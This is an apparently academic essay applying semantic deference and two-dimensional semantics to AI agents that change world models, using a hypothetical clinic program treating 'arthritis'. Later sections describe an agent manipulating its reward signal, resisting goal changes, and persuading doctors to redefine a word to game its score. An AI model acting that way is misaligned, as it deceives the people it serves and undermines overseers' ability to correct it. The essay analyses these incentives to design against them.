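Chains into the future matter because people seem to defer to experts who don't exist yet. Thuns argues that anyone who wants to keep the Groundedness Thesis for semantic deference has to accept such deference. Present experts may collectively be wrong about the nature of fire, so their definition can't finally settle the meaning of "fire". Experts disagree too much about words such as "justice" and "democracy" to offer a common definition, yet they take themselves to be arguing about one thing. In both cases, the speaker would have to defer to an ideal community of future experts. Thuns models this on Charles Sanders Peirce's view that the truth is what inquiry would finally settle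 on if it continued long enough.

Thuns thinks this is too much to accept. That people expect inquiry to converge doesn't show that it will, or that a future agreement already fixes what they mean. Suppose that fishermen centuries ago had come across some very large fish that looked like whales, and called them "whales" too. Later speakers, who knew that the other animals called "whales" were mammals, might say that the fish had never been whales. According to Thuns, hindsight would be misleading them, because the word did apply to the fish until speakers changed its extension. Speakers could also have kept using the word for both, much as people still count crocodiles and lizards, but not birds, as reptiles, although biologists have found that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards.

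Thuns therefore rejects the Groundedness Thesis and allows that many words may be semantically indeterminate even though they seem determinate to their users. This isn't a counterexample to Fodor's argument that deference alone can't give a concept content, because Thuns accepts that where nothing stabilizes a word's meaning, part of that meaning may be missing.

A two-dimensionalist can give different accounts of different fishermen. If a fisherman would have stopped calling the fish "whales" after hearing the zoologists' reasons, his criterion already excluded the fish. Another might have replied to the same reasons that a whale is any huge creature of that shape. His word would then have applied to the fish all along.

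## Carrying a deferential goal from one world model to another

If one of Thuns's fishermen had promised to protect the whales, he would have needed to know whether his promise covered the very large fish that he also called "whales". An artificial agent can face a similar question when it replaces the world model in which its designers stated its goal.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, using "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment. The designers write a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each state of a model they understand, with higher numbers for better states. If the agent comes to believe a different model, the function assigns no number to the new model's states. In de Blanc's example, an agent taught classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature.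 Its old model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them.

People go through such crises too. The AI Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals based on it no longer make sense. But many changes in people's view of the world don't change their goals. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, so people can keep their values when their theory of physics changes. They add in a footnote that they would also like to know what happens to values when the high-level models themselves change. A new classification of diseases is such a change.

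Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the problem, because those inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the agent's effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

### De Blanc's maps between models

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensory signal. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. A matrix A gives the probability of each signal given the new state. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) have the same possible actions and signals.

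He then looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to. φ may also map a new state to several old states with different probabilities, in which case the new state gets the probability-weighted average of their utilities. The map runs from new to old, although the AI Alignment Forum describes the method as mapping old ontologies into new ones.

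De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, however anyone labels their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states exactly, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should nearly do so. He adds a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse, and chooses both maps so that each model can simulate the other. For example, one can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The maps therefore minimize

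Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D adds up, column by column, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each term for the signals, but his explanation and the sizes of the matrices support this version.)

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc searched for the best maps by *hill climbing*, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The best of ten runs gave these correspondences:

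| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end of the new corridor gets utility 1 and every other cell gets 0, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. This seems correct, but the example is easy because the agent can see the right end in both models. If its goal had been to stand in the second cell, the new second cell would have had utility 1 and the middle cell 0.503. De Blanc observes that the agent can nearly recover its original information after translating from one model to the other and back. This is less true of the middle cell, which returns to itself with probability only 0.276.

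De Blanc presented the method as an early proposal meant to start work on the subject. He called it ad hoc and noted that it covers only one class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. He left it to others to deal with continuous models and agents whose sensors change.

### Later work on translating concepts

Recent work has focused on concepts rather than utilities. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Each agent's latent must satisfy *mediation*, which means that once we know its value, knowing X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂. Alice's latent also satisfies *redundancy* if we can work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A latent with both properties is *natural*.

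Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine its value. Bob's latent must account for all the information X₁ and X₂ share, so it also determines the value of Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so the guarantee holds only if each of them alone determines the value of Alice's.

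The results also hold approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. A second batch of 1,000 flips would usually give the same answer, so the majority result is nearly redundant. The theorem implies that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

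Their main example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, observing one chunk gives us almost no more information about a distant one. An agent with de Blanc's temperature goal could therefore carry the goal into any new model that makes the same predictions about two such chunks and explains the connection between them. If f maps the new latent to the old one, the new utility function is U∘f, just as it was U∘φ for de Blanc. But the theorem wouldn't apply to his corridor, because the number of steps from one end to the other differs between the two models.

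Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls natural latents a first answer to whether models that make identical predictions must have variables that translate into one another. He also mentions Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which *Condensation* explains by imagining clerks who answer visitors' questions from a library of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. Putting material that several questions share in a separate notebook reduces the amount of text clerks must fetch. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organizing the answers to the same questions must approximately correspond. *Condensation* warns that a nearly perfect organization isn't always possible, and that the theory doesn't account for the computation required.

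The theorem also assumes that both libraries are used to answer the same questions. A model that predicts how illnesses develop may never have been used to work out what anyone means by "arthritis".

It is unclear how far the concepts of existing AI systems match those of people. Wentworth and Lorell point to the many human-interpretable concepts that researchers seem to find inside neural networks. But *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of associations that people and 21 language models have with the same abstract concepts, and found that even the strongest models had an average correlation of only about 0.33 with people, compared with about 0.91 between people. Larger models weren't reliably closer to the human figure. This is a reason not to assume that a system shares a concept with people just because it uses the same word. It doesn't show that the models misapply the concepts,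 since two speakers can have different associations with a concept and still apply it to the same things.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives translation an even larger role. It recasts AI alignment, usually understood as fitting AI to human values, as the problem of making different world models convertible into one another.

### Translation by scrutability

De Blanc compares the structure of two models, and Wentworth and Lorell compare their predictions. A two-dimensionalist could start instead from the meaning of the goal concept. The following procedure is a reconstruction that applies Chalmers's definition of a primary intension to de Blanc's problem:

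1. Take the primary intension of the old concept.
2. Describe the new model in base vocabulary, without using the old concept. Include who has the goal and when, since the intension may depend on the center of the scenario.
3. Suppose that the new model is true of the actual world, and work out what the intension picks out on that supposition.
4. Put whatever it picks out in place of the old concept in the goal.

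For example, let P(w) again be the set of patients with arthritis in scenario w. If the goal is to treat as many of them as possible, the utility of w is the number of patients in P(w) who receive treatment. When the model changes, the formula stays the same and only the descriptions of the scenarios change.

The procedure uses the primary intension because the agent now thinks the new model may describe the actual world. Suppose the agent had concluded from its old model that "temperature" refers to a certain average over the motions of classical atoms. If it held that reference fixed, as one does when considering a world as counterfactual, it might find no such quantity in the quantum model. The primary intension instead picks out whatever temperature turns out to be if the new model is true. If the agent's criterion for temperature is whatever makes thermometers rise and ice melt, it should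 be able to find temperature in the quantum model. But if its criterion is the motion of tiny solid bodies, nothing in the new model has a temperature, and the agent can't carry its goal over.

Unlike de Blanc's method, the procedure doesn't require the two models to have similar structures. But it can't start without a description of the new model in base vocabulary, and de Blanc points out that programmers may not understand an ontology that an agent has learned from experience. His method can still compare such a model's matrices with those of the old model, even if nobody knows what the new model's states represent.

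### The patients sorted by mechanism

Suppose a program at the invented clinic has the goal of treating patients with arthritis. Its old model sorted the 100 patients by the site of their illness, and its new model sorts them by mechanism, which is either autoimmune (the immune system attacks the body's own tissue), a buildup of crystals, or wear on a part of the body.

| Site | Autoimmune | Crystal deposits | Wear | Total |
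|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 30 | 15 | 25 | 70 |
| Thigh only | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 15 | 25 | 90 |

If the program's criterion for arthritis is an inflamed joint, it still picks out 70 patients, who now belong to three categories. If the criterion is the autoimmune mechanism, it picks out 50. Thirty patients meet both criteria, so a program that switched from the first to the second would stop treating 40 patients and start treating 20 others.

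The new model alone doesn't make "autoimmune" the successor of "arthritis", even though "autoimmune" is its largest category. Suppose "arthritis" in the program meant whatever condition underlies the cases people first called arthritis, and those were the 70 joint cases. No single mechanism accounts for even half of them, so "arthritis" may have no determinate successor.

The program can also apply the criterion of an inflamed joint only if the new model still records where the inflammation is. If the model recorded only mechanisms, the program couldn't separate the 30 autoimmune joint cases from the 20 thigh cases. A map in de Blanc's style could still assign utilities. If it used the frequencies in the table, it would send an autoimmune patient to the old state "joint" with probability 0.6, and every crystal or wear patient to "joint" with certainty. This would give the correct total of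 0.6 × 50 + 15 + 25 = 70 cases of arthritis, but the program couldn't identify which autoimmune patients to treat.

If the program defers completely to the experts about "arthritis", even the complete table is not enough to determine which patients have arthritis. The table is compatible with the joints-only scenario, where the word applies to 70 patients, and with the both-ailments scenario, where it applies to 90. The experts might also have adopted the new classification and reserved "arthritis" for autoimmune illness, in which case it applies to 50. Like a base description of the world, the new model has to represent the speakers and their use of the word before the program can identify those patients.

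A model that leaves speakers out is different from a model of a world without speakers. If the program treated its table as a complete description of the world, it would conclude that it is in the no-word scenario, that nobody has arthritis, and that it has nothing left to do. So it should add a "that's all" claim to its description only if the model covers everything.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests one way a new model might come to include the experts' criterion. Let X₁ be the records of patients and diagnoses at one hospital, and X₂ the records at another. If both hospitals use the same criterion for "arthritis", and nothing else connects their records, we could infer the criterion from either set. Once we knew it, one set would not help us predict the other. The criterion would then be roughly a natural latent, and any model that correctly predicted both sets of records and explained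 their connection would determine it.

This works less well if doctors make the same mistakes. If both hospitals regularly overlook the same rare form of inflammation, the latent variable that connects their records is a shared habit of diagnosis. The program would have learned how doctors apply the word, but it would still have to work out what they should conclude by their own standards.

The program also has to know which speakers matter, which depends on where it, or the people who gave it the goal, are in the model. Demski and Garrabrant treat the general version of this as an open problem. They describe one possible design, in which an agent has introspective knowledge of itself, hypotheses about the universe, and a *bridging hypothesis* that connects them. For a deferential goal, a mistake in the bridging hypothesis could lead the program to defer to the wrong community's doctors.

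### When the program is unsure about usage

Suppose the new model does include speakers, but the program isn't sure how they use "arthritis". It gives a probability of 0.8 to the joints-only scenario and 0.2 to the both-ailments scenario. The expected number of patients with arthritis is then

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 74.

In other words, the 70 joint patients certainly have arthritis, and each of the 20 thigh patients has it with a probability of 0.2.

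Neither scenario has 74 patients with arthritis, so a program that ordered 74 doses would have 4 left over in one and be 16 short in the other. The primary intension gives an extension for each scenario, and the program's credences give each scenario a probability. Together they yield a probability distribution over extensions, but they don't imply that the program should act on the average.

Whether the program needs the average of 74 depends on its goal and its attitude to risk. If it must treat everyone with arthritis and can treat others without harm, it should treat all 90 ill patients. If it must never treat anyone who might not have arthritis, it should treat only the 70 joint patients. It uses the same concept of arthritis in both cases and doesn't need the average in either.

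The usual argument for averaging comes from decision theory. As Levine explains, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if it were maximizing average utility. The axioms require that the agent can compare any two gambles, that its preferences contain no cycles, that small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse its preferences, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportion doesn't change which one it prefers. Someone could understand the word "arthritis" and still reject one of these axioms.

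Even if the program accepts the axioms, it still has to decide how to compare success in different scenarios. It might count the arthritis patients it treats or calculate the fraction of all arthritis patients it treats. Treating one more patient with arthritis adds 1 to the count in either scenario, but adds 1/70 to the fraction in the joints-only scenario and 1/90 in the both-ailments scenario. Neither the axioms nor the meaning of "arthritis" determines which measure to use.

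De Blanc builds averaging into his method by combining a utility function with a map that gives probabilities. But the probability of 0.503 for the middle cell doesn't represent ignorance about the corridor, and the agent couldn't discover by exploring which old cell the middle one really is. The program at the clinic, by contrast, can settle its uncertainty by asking a doctor.

### What deference gains and costs

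If the program does maximize expected utility, we can calculate how much a doctor's answer is worth to it. Suppose it gains 1 for each patient it treats who has arthritis and loses 1 for each patient it treats who doesn't. Without asking, it can treat the 70 joint patients and score 70, or treat all 90 and score 0.8 × (70 − 20) + 0.2 × 90 = 58 on average, so it would treat the 70. If it asks first, it can treat the right patients in either scenario and score 74 on average, so the answer is worth 4 points. A program whose criterion is an inflamed joint would gain nothing from the answer.

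The main advantage of a deferential goal is that it gives the program a reason to act on experts' corrections. When experts correct the program about what "arthritis" covers, the correction is information about how to achieve the goal the program already has.

Designers can also make a goal open to correction from outside. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) observes that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to preserve that goal, since it is less likely to achieve the goal if it stops pursuing it. The paper proposes replacing the goal with one under which the agent takes the actions that would be good by the original goal but accepts updates sent through designated channels. Such an update can change the goal completely, whereas a correction to a deferential goal changes only which patients the goal covers. If the designers told the program to treat patients with "arthritis" when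 they should have told it to treat everyone in pain, its deference about that word gives it no reason to accept the change.

The designers must also decide whether the program defers to experts at a fixed date or to experts at the time it acts. With a fixed date, the program would keep treating the 70 joint patients even if the experts later reserved the word "arthritis" for the 50 autoimmune cases. If it defers to current experts, it will adopt their new usage, but it may have a reason to influence that usage. A program that wanted to leave no arthritis untreated could succeed by persuading doctors to use the word for fewer illnesses. A fixed date prevents this because the earlier usage has already determined which condition the program must treat.

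The main drawback of deference is that the goal can't be expressed in a model that doesn't include speakers. A model of joints, tissues and mechanisms is enough for a program that looks for inflamed joints. A deferential program also needs to represent people, words and corrections, which may be harder to find in a new model than joints are.

According to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, an AI system whose internal ontology couldn't faithfully represent human concepts couldn't reliably follow instructions as people intended them. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would care about its own alien concept of "humans" and might replace us with something else that fitted it. Deference wouldn't solve this, because the system might have an equally alien concept of a speaker. But deference would reduce the number of concepts that designers have to get right, since the same few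 concepts of speakers and usage would serve for every deferential goal. A mistake in one of those concepts would therefore affect every such goal.

It may also be hard to tell whether a program has carried its goal over correctly. The AI Alignment Forum warns that changes in an agent's ontology could go undetected until something goes wrong. Levine reports that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its world model from its behavior alone. A program that treats the 70 joint patients may be looking for inflamed joints, or deferring to experts who it thinks use "arthritis" only for joints. One could test this by having the experts announce that they now apply the word to the thigh ailment too. If the program defers to current experts and believes the announcement, it should start treating the other 20 patients.

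## Where the translation becomes circular

To act on an announcement that "arthritis" now covers the thigh ailment, the program must recognize in its new model that certain things are experts and that they have said something about a word. It must then work out what they mean, and it may have influenced what they say. At each of these points, the program may already need the answer in order to find it. Such a circle is vicious unless something outside it helps to settle the answer.

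### Finding the experts and their words

If "arthritis" means whatever the experts in the relevant community call by that word, understanding it requires the concepts *expert*, *community*, *calls* and *same word*. All four belong to the old model, so the program has to translate them before it can translate "arthritis".

This is harmless if the program can recognize speakers by their behavior and words by their sound, since it can then translate those concepts first and "arthritis" last. The translation becomes circular if the program also defers about the four concepts. Suppose it takes "calls" to mean whatever relation people call "calling". It would need to recognize that relation before it could find out what people call "calling", so the translation would never start.

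The same happens if "expert" means "whoever the experts call an expert". Suppose three doctors call themselves and one another experts, and nobody else, and three faith healers do the same. A group fits the definition if it contains exactly the people whom at least one of its members calls an expert. The doctors fit, but so do the healers, all six people together, and the group with no members. The definition therefore leaves open who the experts are, as in the case of two speakers who only copy each other. If "expert" instead meant "whoever most people at the clinic call an expert", the program could find the experts by counting votes, as long as it could already recognize people and tell when someone calls a person an expert.

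Words may be no easier to identify than experts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) describe in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* how language models break text into tokens, which are often common strings of characters rather than whole words. A system that represented text this way would still have to identify which strings made up a use of "arthritis". Matching the spelling isn't always enough. In their example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain.

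### Definitions that don't defer

One way to avoid the circularity is to define the semantic terms without relying on deference. For example, a person calls a condition "arthritis" if she utters the word to inform someone about that condition, and an expert is someone whose corrections other speakers accept. The program could then look for these patterns of behavior in the new model.

Such definitions are easy to get wrong. The one for "expert" includes a charlatan whom everyone trusts. Defining an expert as whoever best predicts the course of a disease would exclude him, but it might include a statistician who has never used the word "arthritis". The definition gives the translation a starting point, but since the program doesn't defer about "expert", it has no reason to change the definition when people point out that they use the word differently. And if Schwarz is right that understanding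 even "then" takes some deference, few terms may be available for such definitions.

Chalmers's view doesn't require explicit definitions, so the program could rely on examples of experts and non-experts. But if it stored the examples as states of its old model, it would have to translate them too. It could avoid this by storing them as sensory signals, which in de Blanc's setting stay the same when the model changes. It would then have to learn what makes someone an expert from recordings of how experts look and sound.

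### Lewis's joint definition

David Lewis's paper *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) offers another repair, which defines several interdependent terms at once. We first collect what we believe about the terms into one long sentence. We then replace each of them with a variable and keep the words we already understand. If the result is T(x₁, ..., xₙ), the definition of the i-th term is

tᵢ = the i-th member of the only sequence of things that satisfies T.

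None of the defined terms appears on the right-hand side, so the definition isn't circular. Chalmers calls the replacement step *Ramsification*, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

A simple version for the clinic might begin with the claim that there are a group C, a smaller group E within it, and a relation R between people and conditions. Members of C bear R to a condition when they utter "arthritis" to inform someone about it. Members of C usually give way when they disagree with a member of E about a patient. If exactly one choice of C, E and R makes all of this true, then C is the community, E is the experts and R is calling something "arthritis".

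More than one choice may fit, however. Suppose that nurses write "arthritis" in case notes and rheumatologists correct them, while clerks write "arthritis" on insurance claims and the insurer's auditors correct them. Both practices have the structure the definition describes. If the rheumatologists apply the word to 90 patients and the auditors apply it to 70, the definition doesn't tell the program whom to treat. On Lewis's account, the terms name nothing unless exactly one sequence satisfies the theory. He let a near fit count when nothing fits perfectly, but this doesn't help when two things fit equally well.

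The designers could add that the experts' use of the word predicts which treatments will work. That would probably exclude the auditors, but "treatment" would then need a translation too. A theory with few claims may have too many satisfiers, but each added claim makes it more likely that nothing in the new model satisfies the whole theory.

The program also can't replace every word with a variable. The mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell that if we say only that some things stand in relations with a certain structure, almost any large enough collection of things will make our claim true. Chalmers accepts that this defeats attempts to describe the world in purely logical terms, and he considers adding terms for laws, causes or fundamental properties. The program likewise needs some terms whose translation doesn't depend on the joint definition. "Causes" may be one, and the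 sensory signals in de Blanc's setting could supply others, since a microphone signal that matches "arthritis" is the same signal in both models. This would help the program find the word, but it would still have to find the speaker.

### Interpreting speakers without the target concept

Once the program has found the doctors, it has to interpret what they say. Interpreters usually assume that speakers are right most of the time. If the program uses its old concept of arthritis to judge who is right, it relies on the concept it was trying to translate.

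Suppose the old concept covers only the 70 joint patients, but the doctors apply "arthritis" to 69 of them and to 19 of the 20 thigh patients. A program that treats this concept as the standard of correctness will conclude that the doctors mean inflammation of the joints and have misdiagnosed 20 people. It would reach the same conclusion about their meaning however they used the word, so its deference would have no effect.

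The program could instead treat its old concept as a hypothesis about what the doctors mean. On the joints-only hypothesis, the doctors have made 20 mistakes, and on the both-ailments hypothesis they have made 2. Suppose the program starts 99.9% confident that they use the word only for joints, and assumes they have an independent 5% chance of misclassifying each patient. Each time they apply the word to a thigh patient, the evidence favors the both-ailments hypothesis by 19 to 1. After three such patients, the program should give that hypothesis a probability of about 87%. Relying on the target concept is therefore harmless if evidence can overrule it and the program considers the right hypotheses. A program that compares only sites of inflammation will never discover that the doctors mean an autoimmune mechanism.

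The program can describe much of the relevant evidence without using the word "arthritis" for the disease. This evidence includes the state of each patient's tissues, who said the word about whom, what treatment followed, and who spoke differently after whose remark. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that people judge what others refer to from public performance of this kind, such as how they distinguish cases, accept corrections and return to a topic. A nurse may stop arguing because she is tired rather than because she accepts a correction, so the program should also check whether she applies the word differently to the next patient.

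An example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye shows why reactions to new information matter more than a list of which words people applied to which things. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her remark to be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that her remark was false, because she meant the animal. Someone who knew only what was in the window and what she said would probably agree with her listeners. But if Sita took back her remark after a closer look, that would be evidence that she meant the animal, and we can describe her retraction without using "bat" in either sense.

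The circle is harder to avoid if the target concept is about meaning or agreement. Suppose the goal is to treat patients only with their consent, where "consent" means whatever people in the community call "consent". To interpret the community, the program has to distinguish people who sincerely accept a correction from people who give in under pressure, which is very close to distinguishing consent from its absence. The program might have to define "consent" jointly with the other semantic terms, which would work only if a single set of things fitted all of them.

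### Whether a language model's words refer

An artificial agent may itself use the word "arthritis" when it writes notes or answers questions. Its use might then help determine what its goal covers. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's words refer to anything, and whether they could get their reference from human speakers.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that a language model's words could refer, because the text on which the model trains has a history of meaningful use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt one of their examples, in which Lucy first learns of the mathematician Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. She refers to Peano because she got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen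 say that a model can get names in the same way.

According to Rhee, Koch (2025) develops this argument using Kripke's chains of reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) set stricter conditions, requiring that a model's internal states carry information about the world and have a selection history that gives them the function of carrying it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the term *weak deference* for the condition that a speaker acquired a word by interacting with a community that uses it with a certain meaning. They argue that the speaker must also intend to use the word as others do. In their view, a system trained to predict tokens could at most have intentions about tokens, so its outputs have no literal meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection and argued that the required intention would have to be very slight, such as an unconscious intention to belong to a linguistic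 community. They admit that they see no clear argument for or against the claim that models can have such an intention.

Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of the token's initial encoding, but later layers change the representation based on the surrounding words. The model can therefore represent the difference between the two senses, though this doesn't show that it intends either.

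*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as split and cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The survey predates current models, and its question was about understanding, which may require more than reference.

Rhee takes the intermediate position that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on human practice, but adds that a historical chain doesn't explain how inherited reference guides what a model does. In the clinic, the program's word might refer to arthritis through such a chain even if the program couldn't identify a single patient who had it, and it also needs that ability to carry out its goal.

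The program can also affect usage whether or not its words refer. If patients learned from it to apply "arthritis" to the thigh ailment, and doctors came to follow their patients, the community's word might change its reference, as "Madagascar" did. Evidence of such a change would have to show that people were applying words to different things than before. If people merely began to repeat words that a model uses often, that would show that the model had influenced their style, but the words could still apply to the same things.

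A program that learns usage from written records may also learn from its own writing. Suppose it writes 90% of the clinic's notes, copying the usage in the previous round, and the doctors write the other 10%. If the doctors start applying "arthritis" to every thigh patient, and nobody did so before, the notes will apply it to only about 65% of thigh patients after ten rounds. The doctors' usage eventually prevails because they don't copy the previous notes. If they did, the existing usage would continue. The program could ignore its own notes, but that wouldn't remove the influence it had already had on the doctors.

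### When a question changes what a sentence means

Even asking experts about a word can change how they use it. Suppose the doctors' understanding of "arthritis" leaves open whether it covers the thigh ailment. The program asks them, and they decide that it does. If the program defers to current experts, "the thigh patients have arthritis" has no determinate truth value before the question and is true afterwards, because the doctors have adopted a new criterion.

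Chalmers calls a sentence *semantically fragile* if investigating whether it is true changes the proposition it expresses. He contrasts this with *alethically fragile* truths, whose truth value changes when someone properly investigates them. An example comes from the logician Frederic Fitch. If P is a truth that nobody ever knows, then "P, and nobody knows that P" is true. Anyone who came to know P would make the whole sentence false without changing its meaning.

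Semantic fragility can be harmless. If the doctors extend the word after comparing tissue samples, the program's question has only prompted them to exercise the judgment the program relies on. But if they would answer "no" to "You wouldn't call this arthritis, would you?" and "yes" to "This is arthritis too, isn't it?", the program's wording determines whether the word covers 70 or 90 patients.

Chalmers avoids Fitch's problem by having the reasoner consider the world from outside, where investigating the world doesn't change it. The program could imitate this by asking what the doctors' criterion was just before it spoke to them. But it also has to act, and its actions help determine which description of the future is true.

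### Which day's usage counts

Let K(w, t) be the criterion that experts attach to "arthritis" at time t in scenario w. The designers have to choose t, which might be the day they set the goal, the time when the program treats a patient, or some later date.

Suppose the program has 60 doses and its goal is to leave as few arthritis patients untreated as possible. The doctors apply the word "arthritis" to all 90 ill patients, 50 of whom have an autoimmune illness. In each plan below, the program treats the same 60 people, including those 50. In two of the plans, it also persuades the doctors to reserve "arthritis" for autoimmune illness. The table shows how many arthritis patients go untreated under each reading of the goal.

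| Plan | Usage when the designers set the goal | Usage at the time of treatment | Usage next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat 60 patients and leave usage alone | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Treat 60 patients, then persuade the doctors | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Persuade the doctors, then treat 60 patients | 30 | 0 | 0 |

No patient is better off under the second or third plan than under the first. If usage at the time of treatment counts, the program can get a perfect score by persuading the doctors first. If next year's usage counts, persuading them afterwards also works. Only the fixed date removes its incentive to change how people talk.

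A designer might try to prevent this by making the reference rigid, so that "arthritis" picks out the same condition in every counterfactual world. In the clinic matrix, this means applying the criterion from one row in every column. Let w_d be the world that results from decision d, and let t be the time of the usage that selects the row. If t is earlier than the decision, rigidity works, because K(w_d, t) is the same whatever the program decides and persuading the doctors changes only how they talk. If t is later, K(w_d, t) can differ between decisions, so the program's decision helps select the row even though the criterion stays constant within it.

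One could reply that the program should predict next year's usage, fix the reference accordingly, and consider all its options as counterfactual. It would then count 30 untreated patients under every plan if it expects the doctors to keep their present usage, and none under every plan if it expects to persuade them, so it would see no advantage in persuading them. But its prediction is partly about its own behavior, and nothing in the goal favors one prediction over the other. And a program that followed *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates each option on the supposition that one actually chooses it, would still prefer persuasion.

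Alternatively, the program could judge all outcomes by how the doctors use the word "arthritis" when it makes each decision. It would then gain nothing by persuading them to change their usage, since it would still judge the outcome by their earlier usage. But if it expected the doctors to narrow the word tomorrow for good scientific reasons, it would also expect its own later decisions to neglect 40 patients who have arthritis by today's standard. It would therefore have a reason to stop the doctors from changing their minds.

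A fixed date avoids both problems, but its main drawback is that it excludes later corrections to the criterion. If on the chosen date the doctors used "arthritis" only for joint ailments, and they later extended the term to the thigh ailment because it responded to the same drugs, the program would still treat only the 70 joint patients.

Some corrections would still count, such as a doctor telling the program that a swollen knee is only an injury, or a historian showing that it had misread the old records. If speakers on the chosen date used the word in the way De Brabanter and Leclercq call indexical, later discoveries about the nature of the disease would count too. But the evidence about past usage would become harder to interpret as the original speakers died. And if a disease got its name only after the chosen date, the program would have no experts' criterion to borrow.

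A compromise is to use the criterion future experts would have had without the program's influence. In the example, this gives 30 untreated patients under every plan, and it allows the doctors to revise their usage on their own. But the program would have to estimate how people would have talked without it, which becomes harder the more they rely on it. The compromise also excludes useful influence. If the program discovered that the joint and thigh ailments had a common cause, and the doctors extended "arthritis" for that reason, the program would have to ignore their new usage. The designers could let it count changes caused by good evidence but not those caused by persuasion. The program would then also need to carry the concept of good evidence into its new model.
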